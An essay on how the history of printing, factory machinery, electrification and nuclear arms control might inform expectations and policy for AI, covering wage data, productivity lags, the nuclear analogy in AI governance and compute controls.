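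A book could even come out under an author's name against his will. John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, spent decades measuring the positions of stars and did not want to publish until he had finished. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published his observations anyway, in an edition that Halley had altered and Flamsteed considered full of errors. Flamsteed later got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. His own version appeared in 1725, after his death. The 1712 edition had Flamsteed's name on the title page, so an astronomer who bought it would have had to learn from someone else that Flamsteed had disowned it.

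In 1631 the king's official Bible printer left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, a misprint that Eisenstein and Johns both discuss. Eisenstein observes that scribes could not have made such a standardized error, and that print could spread a scholar's correction just as widely as a printer's mistake. Johns focuses more on the punishment. The printer had to pay a fine, and the archbishop of Canterbury also made him publish three Greek texts. In his reading, accurate Bibles depended on somebody punishing careless printers.

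The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Print, unlike hand copying, let readers in different cities check the same page, but someone still had to check it and answer for the result. Printed copies also varied. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of Johns's *The Nature of the Book*, no two copies of the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays, are alike. Stallybrass, another historian of the book, accepts that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but thinks printing had even more revolutionary effects than she proposed.

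The timing supports Johns's view. The sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were a time of anxiety about errors and excess, as Johns (2006) notes in a review of work by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick. If nearly identical copies had been enough to make books trustworthy, readers should have felt the benefit within a generation or two of the press's arrival. Johns agrees with McKitterick that the effects people now credit to Gutenberg developed over a long period, which McKitterick follows into the nineteenth century.

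### Title pages, indexes and errata

Scholars had complained about having too many books since antiquity. *Too Much to Know* (Blair, 2011) explains that after printing arrived, a much larger share of educated people felt overloaded and looked for remedies. Printers supplied many of these remedies because books that were easier to use were easier to sell.

Medieval manuscripts had no title page, since the buyer had usually ordered the book and knew what it was. Printers had to attract strangers, so by about 1500 they were advertising their books with a title page that gave the title, the author, the printer's or bookseller's name, and generally a date. The names also let dissatisfied readers know whom to blame. But Blair points out that title pages could deceive, because some printers put new ones on unsold copies, promising a new and improved edition.

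Scholars were making alphabetical indexes for the Bible and other major works in the thirteenth century, before print, but an index was usually a separate manuscript, and few people owned one. Printers bound the index into every copy and advertised it on the title page. In 1513 Aldus Manutius of Venice published a commentary on the Roman poet Martial that scholars valued as a Latin dictionary. It explained words in the order Martial had used them, so readers needed an index to look one up. Aldus numbered both sides of every leaf, probably for the first time in a printed book, and used those numbers in the index.

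Errata lists, which set out the mistakes in a book, also relied on printed copies sharing the same page layout. In 1528 Johannes Froben of Basel published an edition of Erasmus's *Adages* with errata listed by page and line, probably the first list of its kind. Readers looked up each line and corrected it by hand. According to the University of Cambridge, printers often included an apology and an invitation to "amend with thy pen". Such a list would have been useless for manuscripts, since the twelfth line of page forty held different words in each copy. Eisenstein therefore regards errata as evidence for her view, even though each list also shows that the book contained mistakes.

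### Reference books

Page numbers helped readers who already had the right book, but in 1522 the Italian jurist Giovanni Nevizzano complained that there were so many books that people could not find the ones they needed. Conrad Gesner, a Swiss scholar, tried to solve this in 1545 with the *Bibliotheca universalis*, which listed some 12,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. Three years later he added a subject index to help readers find one or two useful books on a topic. Gesner complained about useless books but listed them with the good ones and let readers choose.

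Other compilers selected passages themselves. Domenico Nani Mirabelli's *Polyanthea*, a collection of excerpts arranged under headings, went through more than 40 editions and had grown to 2.5 million words by the early seventeenth century. Compilers saved time by cutting passages out of notes, letters and even printed books and gluing them into place.

Large reference books also predated print. In the thirteenth century Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican friar, compiled an encyclopedia of about 4.5 million words, but it was so expensive to copy that only two complete medieval sets survive. Printers, by contrast, had a reason to sell large books whole, and many people could buy them.

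In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz issued an edict against faulty printing, false claims of authorship and insults to the church. Blair finds that such attempts to improve quality by law had little impact, and after the Reformation censors concentrated on religion.

### Newspapers

Regular newspapers began in Strasbourg in 1605. Johann Carolus had been selling handwritten newsletters to rich subscribers, and he started printing them because copying took too long. He asked the city council to stop others from reprinting his news, but it refused. Amsterdam had a newspaper by 1618, and a Leipzig printer started a daily in 1650.

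Carolus depended on the post, which brought him letters from Venice, Vienna, Prague and other cities on a regular schedule. He printed each report under the place and date of writing, so readers could see how old it was and compare it with one from another city. Unlike a pamphleteer, who might never need the same customer twice, a newspaper publisher wanted people to buy next week's issue. That gave him some reason to avoid obvious fabrications, but just as much reason to flatter his readers and avoid offending the local ruler.

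### Journals and referees

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, a scientific body in London, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665, two months after a learned journal had started in Paris. He ran it as his own business and hoped to live on the profits. He printed letters and reports from scholars across Europe and noted when they had written, which helped settle who had discovered something first. *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, by kfitz, quotes a passage in which Johns describes the learned periodical as a way for writers to limit the power of printers and booksellers. Johns adds that a group of writers could license its own books to mark them as credible. The Royal Society had that power, and its council ordered some of its members to look over Oldenburg's issues before they appeared.

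Palmer jokes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Inquisition accidentally invented peer review. The Royal Society council's check did resemble a censor's, but it differed greatly from modern refereeing, in which an editor asks independent experts whether a paper is sound. The Society took over *Philosophical Transactions* in 1752 and had a committee vote on papers. It began collecting written reports from referees in the 1830s, but many other journals still relied on their editors. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from an American journal because he was annoyed that it had been shown to a referee, even though the referee had found a real mistake. *Nature* did not require refereeing until 1973. By then science had become too specialized for editors to judge everything themselves, and photocopiers had made it easy to send papers out.

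### The Statute of Anne

Piracy made it harder to know whether a book was what its author had written, and cost publishers money. In 1469 a Venetian printer obtained the exclusive right to sell a book for a limited time, and from then on rulers granted such privileges one by one. English printers relied on the Stationers' Company's monopoly until 1695, and Johns sees copyright as its replacement.

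The Statute of Anne, which took effect in April 1710, gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for fourteen years, and for fourteen more if he was still alive then. Books already in print got a single term of twenty-one years. A pirate forfeited his copies and owed a penny for every sheet.

Authors gained copyright in law for the first time, but most sold it to a bookseller along with the manuscript. London booksellers then argued that they also owned their titles forever under common law, a claim the House of Lords rejected in 1774. Copyright helped readers identify the lawful edition of a book, but it did not require anyone to check the contents.

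### Professors, schools and the German language

Some of printing's benefits to learning came long before journals or copyright. Dittmar and Seabold report on the LSE blog that before printing, Italian professors earned on average 70–90% more than skilled workers. A few very well-paid professors raised that average, and the median professor earned the same as a skilled worker. Professors' salaries rose sharply after presses spread through Italy in the 1470s. The largest increases went to teachers of anatomy, astronomy, medicine and natural philosophy, and universities moved their courses toward these subjects and away from law, rhetoric and theology.

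Dittmar and Seabold argue that scholars' pay rose because print changed how they made their reputations. Authors earned little from their books, because the market was small and their rights were weak, but states and universities competed to hire talented people. The study compares earlier and later years, so a general rise in pay could have had other causes. The larger rise in the sciences is better evidence, and it fits Eisenstein's point that presses could repeat diagrams, charts and tables exactly.

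Ordinary readers gained more from books in their own language. In *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) compared cities that became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic. In the decade before 1517, a third of printed works were in local languages, mainly German, and most of the rest were in Latin. In the decade after, religious printing in local languages grew in Protestant cities by 50% more than in Catholic ones, relative to its earlier level. For nonreligious works the difference was 26%, averaged over three decades. Latin printing showed no such difference, which makes it less likely that Protestant cities were just printing more of everything.

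The number of German schools also rose strongly in Protestant cities within about two decades. Luther had demanded these schools so that ordinary people could read the Bible. But these results measure the effect of the Reformation, and presses had operated for more than sixty years without producing the same change. Printers needed a standard written German that people in different regions could understand, and Luther and his colleagues helped supply it. Binzel and colleagues found that printing in local languages grew more in Protestant cities whose dialect was close to Wittenberg's. Standardization took a very long time, and the first comprehensive German dictionary dates from 1852.

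### Did printing make cities richer?

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) provides the best-known estimate of printing's economic effect. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had acquired a press before 1500 grew about 60% faster than otherwise similar cities. The cities with presses had not been growing significantly faster before. Dittmar suggests that print spread commercial skills. The first known printed mathematics book, published at Treviso in 1478, taught arithmetic to future merchants, and hundreds of business manuals followed.

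The 60% figure compares growth rates, so it makes the advantage sound larger than it was. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* puts the advantage at 21 percentage points over the century, or about 0.2 percentage points a year, when the average city grew by 30%.

Most of the effect came from ports, where merchants could make the best use of the new skills. Elsewhere the advantage was modest and could have been due to chance. Dittmar also had to measure population because nobody has income figures for most of these cities, but a town can grow without its people becoming richer. Before adjustments, the printing cities' lead shrank from 20 points in 1600 to 7 in 1800. The lead lasted better once he allowed for printers' preference for large cities, which tended to grow slowly. German printing cities had fallen behind by 1800, partly because of the Thirty Years' War, and Dittmar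 says religious conflict may have canceled some of the gains from print.

Dittmar used distance from Mainz to show that the press was the cause, as Rubin did for religion, and the same doubts apply about what else that distance might affect. The 60% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that early presses helped trading cities, but a poor guide to how much a new information technology adds to a whole economy.

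### How long did adaptation take?

The dates do not support any fixed estimate of how long a society needs to adapt to a new medium, although people who cite Harari's two centuries sometimes treat them as one.

| What changed | Date | Years after 1450 | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page numbers keyed to an index | 1513 | 63 | A printer selling a dictionary |
| Errata by page and line | 1528 | 78 | A printer known for scholarly books |
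| General bibliography | 1545 | 95 | A scholar and his readers |
| Regular newspaper | 1605 | 155 | A newsletter seller saving labor |
| *Philosophical Transactions* | 1665 | 215 | An editor who needed an income, and scientists |
| Statute of Anne | 1710 | 260 | Booksellers, and some authors |
| Refereeing required at *Nature* | 1973 | 523 | Editors and scientists |

Harari's figure is about right for newspapers and scientific associations, the institutions he mentions. Someone who looked at indexes instead would conclude that Europe adapted within a lifetime. The last figure in the table, for refereeing, hardly measures a delay in adapting to print, because refereeing dealt with a volume of specialized research that did not exist in 1665.

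The quick changes were mostly those a printer could make alone and profit from at once. Aldus could number his pages without anyone's permission, whereas Carolus needed a postal network, and copyright needed an act of Parliament that bound every rival in the trade. The archbishop of Mainz issued his edict only thirty-five years after Gutenberg's press, but acting early was not enough, because no group gained by enforcing it.

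Commercial motives worked well where buyers could judge the result for themselves. A customer in a bookshop could see whether a dictionary had an index, but he had to rely on the names attached to a book to judge whether its contents were true. Kramer's witch-hunting manual carried impressive names, so a cautious judge in 1490 would have had good reason to trust it.

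## Factory machinery, electricity and nuclear weapons as other precedents

The last of the five tests is whether another equally fair comparison would give a different answer. People who argue about AI also often compare it to factory machinery, electricity and nuclear weapons. Machinery made Britain richer for decades before most of its workers gained much. American factories bought their first electric motors in the 1880s but got little extra output from them until the 1920s. Governments began negotiating over the control of nuclear weapons within a year of Hiroshima, whereas Europe's rulers took decades to do anything systematic about the press.

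### Engels' pause

In an 1845 book on the English working class, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' pause* (2009), thinks Engels was largely right. Between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12%. The real wage did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into wide use. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

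Allen explains the pause by the time it took to accumulate capital. The new machines made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Property owners did most of the saving, so these profits funded the new mills and railways, but accumulating enough capital took decades. Meanwhile, profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Once investment had caught up with the new technology, wages rose in line with output. If Allen is right, the profits that increased inequality also financed growth, and taxing them heavily in 1820 might have prolonged the pause.

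Other historians blame bad luck, such as poor harvests, the wars against Napoleon, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen answers that his model fits the figures well without them, which is a reason to doubt that they were the main cause. They could still have made the pause worse.

### The dispute over the wage data

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the 12% figure with three other estimates.

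| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, newer figures | 38% |

By Clark's estimate, wages rose faster than output and there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates. But Crafts, who helped produce the output figures Allen used, thinks the gap between output growth and wage growth was much smaller than in Allen's headline numbers.

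He also disputes where the money went. Suppose a mill owner pays a spinner ten shillings a week for thirty years, while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The spinner can buy no more bread, but the owner now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. If the spinner also produces twice as much cloth, his share of what the mill earns has not changed. To find labor's share of national income, therefore, wages have to be compared with the price of what the country produces, not with the price of what workers buy:

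labor's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen lacked a suitable price series and used the cost of living instead. With newer data, Crafts finds that labor's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. Profits did take a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

Crafts adds that Britain's population grew at more than 1% a year between 1770 and 1820. The old economy could have supported growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling, and he calculates that the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter in that economy. He sees the period as one of slow productivity growth, and says economists who want an example of machines sharply reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

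His correction matters a great deal for claims about who received the income, but less for claims about how people lived. By his own figures, half a century of industrialization had by 1820 raised the average worker's purchasing power by less than 12%.

### The handloom weavers

Nobody in this dispute denies that the handloom weavers suffered badly. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the boom that came first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. The cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and weaving was still a trade that people could learn quickly and practice at home. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779,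 but they stopped because people who lost work in spinning could take up weaving.

Mechanized weaving brought no such relief. The average handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

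The number of weavers nevertheless rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and spinning, the obvious other trade, was already mechanized.

Overcrowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably caused much of the early decline. The power loom cannot explain the start of this collapse, because piece rates for muslin in Bolton were falling from 1800, and as late as 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and over 200,000 handloom weavers. The early power looms were also hardly faster than a handloom. But by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, which ended any hope of recovery.

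The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him. They use the episode to distinguish machines that only replace workers from machines that also create new tasks for them, as the railways later did. Spinning machines replaced spinners but created work for weavers, whereas the power loom created few jobs.

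They also stress that workers had less power than mill owners. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. The law forbade workers to bargain together, but mill owners could agree not to hire people who had quit a nearby mill.

### The Luddites and the reforms

Textile workers who could not vote or strike broke machines instead. In March 1811 an armed band attacked a stocking workshop at Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed frames that knitted wide cloth for cheap stockings. The attackers said they were following General Ludd, a fictional leader. Over the next year the attacks spread to the woolen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester.

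Luddites opposed particular uses of machinery rather than machinery in general. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* points out that the cloth trade had lived with major inventions since the water mill in the thirteenth century. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, they opposed employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and push down wages. They sent petitions and wrote to officials, but also threatened informers with death.

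The government made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent in about 13,000 troops, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, or 12,000, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, part of a textbook. Wellington's army in Spain was several times larger in 1812, so the textbook is wrong to claim that Britain had fewer troops fighting Napoleon on the continent. A special court at York had seventeen men hanged in January 1813, and the textbook puts the total number hanged at sixty to seventy. The main wave of attacks ended in December 1812, partly because of the repression and partly, according to EBSCO, because trade had improved.

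Parliament eventually met some of the workers' needs. It legalized unions in 1824 but restricted them again the next year. In 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* dates the right to picket peacefully to 1859 and full legal recognition of unions to 1871, when a weaver who was twenty in 1806 would have been eighty-five.

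Acemoglu and Johnson partly credit the spread of voting rights and unions for higher wages in the later nineteenth century. But by Allen's figures, wages began to rise with output in the 1840s, well before most of these reforms, so investment and new kinds of work probably started the recovery. Unions may have helped workers keep their share afterwards, and the factory laws clearly improved working conditions.

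This history is a good reason to doubt that higher productivity will automatically raise wages, and Acemoglu and Johnson use it to make that point about AI. It is a poor guide to how long a pause in wage growth would last. In Allen's model, that depended on how quickly a country of small private firms could save enough to build mills and railways, but AI companies can raise money from investors all over the world.

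### Electric motors in old factories

American manufacturers had to wait a long time for much benefit from electricity, whereas British mill owners had profited from their machines quickly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories the Americans already had. A steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop.

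The first manufacturers to use electricity changed only the power source of this system. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the shafts and belts that the steam engine had turned before. In the next stage, which engineers called group drive, each of several motors turned a short shaft for a group of machines. In the last stage, unit drive, every machine had its own motor.

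Unit drive made the shafts unnecessary, and most of the benefit came from removing them, with fuel savings a smaller part. A manufacturer could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. The building could have one story and light walls, since it no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, and one department could shut down for changes while the others kept running.

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). He writes that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos everywhere but no sign of their effect in the productivity statistics. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electric motors' share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

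Owners had good reason to wait. Suppose an old steam-driven factory spends $10 in running costs to make an article. A new electric one could make it for $7, plus $4 to pay for the building and machines. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he keeps it going, because $10 is less than $11. A new owner would have to pay for a building either way and would choose electricity. Owners therefore replaced old factories only when they wore out or when expansion required new ones. Some plants were still turning their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

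Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, as large power stations replaced small generators in individual factories. David and Wright attribute part of this drop to political changes that let power companies escape regulation by town governments and build regional networks.

Devine's figures imply that output per hour in manufacturing rose by only 12% between 1909 and 1919, but by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half in the 1920s. Electric motors already supplied half of the power in factories by 1919, so installing them cannot have been enough to produce these gains.

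But the 1920s differed from the previous decade in other ways. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages rose to 50% to 70% above their level of ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor carefully. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading, and large firms were learning to coordinate their supplies. Ford cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. David and Wright think electricity and the new labor market reinforced each other. They find the surge in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which fits a general cause such as electricity, but expensive labor also affected every industry.

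Paul David used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity. One part of his explanation, that factories kept steam plants that were still too good to scrap, applies poorly to AI, because an office that already has computers can start using AI without a new building. The other part, that people have to rearrange the work before a new tool raises productivity, is a more plausible reason to expect delay.

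### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons are the best example of governments trying to control a technology from the start. In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, under which no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

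The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls to follow. Baruch's order would have required the Soviets to stop their own program while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

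More than twenty years after the Baruch Plan, governments agreed on a less ambitious arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It took effect in 1970, let the five states that had already tested bombs keep them, and required those states to pursue disarmament in good faith. Other members promised never to acquire bombs, gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. A member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and measure it and put seals and cameras on the stores.

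In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but left in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say by how much. Many members did not want them or relied on American protection, and might have gone without them anyway.

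### The near misses

Another reason people say nuclear control worked is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The treaty deserves little credit for that, because it was designed to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons, not to stop states that already had them from using them. The world also came close to nuclear war several times.

On 27 October 1962, while Kennedy's advisers were holding the deliberations that Neustadt and May admired, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. The ships' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system.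 In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, guessed correctly that this was a false alarm.

If five such incidents each carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore what one would expect from fairly bad odds and a little luck. Nobody knows the real odds, but near misses are better evidence about the danger than the absence of war, which is subject to survivorship bias. Optimists can say that officers like Petrov were there to catch errors and did catch them.

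### What AI researchers borrow from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the years before the treaty. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, looks at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first bomb. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe study the Baruch Plan and find that for a few years after 1944, statesmen were so shocked by the bomb that they took seriously proposals that would normally have sounded naive.

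Others borrow ideas about rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt deterrence, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, a state that tried to dominate the world with a superhuman AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent races. They find that spending on safety can increase the danger if it makes developers confident enough to release immature systems sooner.

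Many of the works propose institutions, most often an "IAEA for AI". Some newer ones look at the regulation of nuclear power stations. Operators must show in advance that they can keep risks below a set limit, and some researchers want the same rule for AI developers.

The main objections concern differences between the two technologies. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI is a general-purpose technology, and it is being built by private companies rather than by governments, as the bomb was. Software is easy to copy, hard to inspect and quick to change, and Makrehchi agrees that traditional treaties may be too slow for it. No event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Several researchers add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

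Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the cases differ, because it supplies a vocabulary, shows people what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history. But if the comparison is useful whether or not the cases are alike, its usefulness is not evidence that AI will turn out the same way. Her sample of 43 works also favors the analogy, because she included only works that drew on the nuclear case in some depth and made recommendations from it, which leaves out anyone who considered the comparison and abandoned it.

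Private ownership of AI is a weak objection, since private companies run many nuclear power stations under strict licenses. AI's general use is a serious objection to a ban, because a ban would give up so many benefits, but it is a weaker objection to inspections. The ease of copying AI is the most serious objection, because nuclear control has depended on a material that is very hard to make.

### Chips and uranium

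Some researchers hope that the chips used to train AI can play the same role as that material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares enriching uranium to training an AI model. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of the kind of uranium that splits easily. Uranium with a low proportion of that kind can fuel a power station, and uranium with a high proportion can make a bomb. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use thousands of chips in a data center to train a model, which may or may not be dangerously capable. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both need large installations that outsiders can find.

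Inspectors could therefore borrow methods from the nuclear agencies, such as giving each advanced chip a serial number, recording its sales, and checking that it is in the data center where its owner says it is. Chips would be easier to control in one respect, because only one company in the world carries out some of the steps in making advanced chips, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

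Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border and inspectors can test a sample to measure its enrichment, but chips give off no such signal. Inspectors also can't tell what chips are computing by counting them, and with current techniques, finding out might expose commercial or military secrets.

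The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons arises after training. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model with far less computing power than it took to train. It is as if the first country to enrich uranium could send it to everyone else for free. Published information about bomb design has done little harm by comparison, because a design is useless without the material. People who download published weights can skip training, which is the stage that the inspectors are watching.

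Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it. The delay would still be useful if governments used it to prepare. With uranium, the physical obstacle has lasted eighty years, which gave the treaty time to develop through a series of crises.

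### Where the precedents give opposite advice

The table sets the three cases beside printing.

| | Printing | Factory machinery | Electricity | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What spread | Presses and cheap texts | Spinning machines, then power looms | Motors, then factories designed for them | Civilian reactors to about thirty countries, bombs to nine |
| Who controlled it | Printers under many different rulers | Mill owners | Manufacturers and power companies | Governments |
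| Who lost | Copyists, and people persecuted with the help of print | Handloom weavers | Mainly owners of plants built for steam | The victims of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and weapons tests |
| How long adjustment took | 105 to 260 years, depending on the end date | About 60 years for wages, 90 for union rights | About 45 years | 25 years to a working treaty, with the danger of war unsolved |
| What helped | Peace settlements, reference books, journals, copyright | Investment, new kinds of work, later votes and unions | Cheap power, new buildings, expensive labor | A scarce material, inspections, a shared interest in limiting the bomb, luck |

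The predictions drawn from these three precedents are mostly compatible, since AI could hold down wages, take years to raise productivity and be dangerous in the wrong hands. The advice drawn from them conflicts more often, because a single policy can affect all three outcomes.

The precedents conflict most clearly over whether to publish AI models. David and Wright report that Ford deliberately explained his production methods to other manufacturers, which is one reason they spread so fast in the 1920s. The electricity precedent therefore favors publishing models, so that thousands of firms can work out how to use them. The damage the Index did to Italian scholarship is another reason to publish. The nuclear precedent favors keeping the weights of the most dangerous models secret, since nobody can take them back after release. A government could allow ordinary models to be published and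 keep the most dangerous ones secret, but it would have to tell them apart before release. That may be hard, given that the censors let Copernicus through.

The choice of precedent also affects how quickly a government would act. A minister who thinks of electricity will not worry if AI has done little for productivity after ten years, and will leave firms to reorganize. One who thinks of the weavers will want to help displaced workers at once, because the general recovery came too late for most weavers. The two could agree to pay displaced workers and leave the technology alone. Neither precedent would be much use to a colleague worried about weapons, who would learn from 1946 that rivals may stop listening once they have their own programs.

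The precedents are hardest to reconcile on how many companies should be allowed to build the most capable models. Inspectors can watch three companies far more easily than three hundred, so the nuclear precedent favors strict licenses and few license-holders. But Acemoglu and Johnson blame the weavers' treatment on a small group of owners facing workers with little bargaining power, and England's licensed printers used their monopoly to keep books expensive. A government could license a few companies and tax their profits heavily. But if Allen is right about how Britain paid for its mills and railways, the tax would have a drawback, because it would fall on profits like those that eventually ended the pause in wage growth.

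## Where AI differs from printing and other earlier technologies

Advice drawn from a precedent fails if AI differs from it in a way that affects the outcome, even if historians understand the precedent correctly. People who distrust the comparison with printing point mainly to five differences: AI spreads faster than the press did, it can act without a person choosing each step, a few companies build the best models, those models help to build the next ones, and some AI failures might be permanent.

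### Speed

Fifty years after Gutenberg, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. These figures measure different things, since most people in a city with a press never bought a book, but printing still looks slow by comparison. Prices also fell more slowly. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a late-2026 post on the blog One Useful Thing, reports that the cost of getting one correct answer from AI on an exam that regularly stumps graduate students has fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. Book prices fell by 2.4% a year after Gutenberg, and at that rate a 750-fold fall would have taken about 270 years.

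AI was able to spread quickly because billions of people already had phones and internet connections. Palmer counts the whole process as starting with the computer, and by that count it is already about as old as printing was in 1500.

Wide use of a technology also doesn't mean that it has deeply changed how people work, since someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last week counts as a user. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026. Factory owners likewise gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories.

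Jarvis is reassured by the lesson from printing that institutions will have decades to catch up, but Sidley doubts it. The lesson may still hold for harms that depend on employers reorganizing their work, such as the loss of a whole occupation. It looks much weaker for harms that require only that many people use AI, such as fraud or propaganda. Even the rulers of the 1520s did not have decades once cheap pamphlets appeared, since the Peasants' War began seven years after Luther's theses.

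### Agency

Harari objects to the comparison because AI can make decisions, whereas a press cannot decide what to print. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans disagree. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what others have written and learned, and that treating it as an intelligent agent in the making is a mistake. They group it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, asking a chatbot a question is a bit like looking something up in a huge collection of excerpts such as Mirabelli's *Polyanthea*, except that the chatbot composes a new passage from the text it was trained on.

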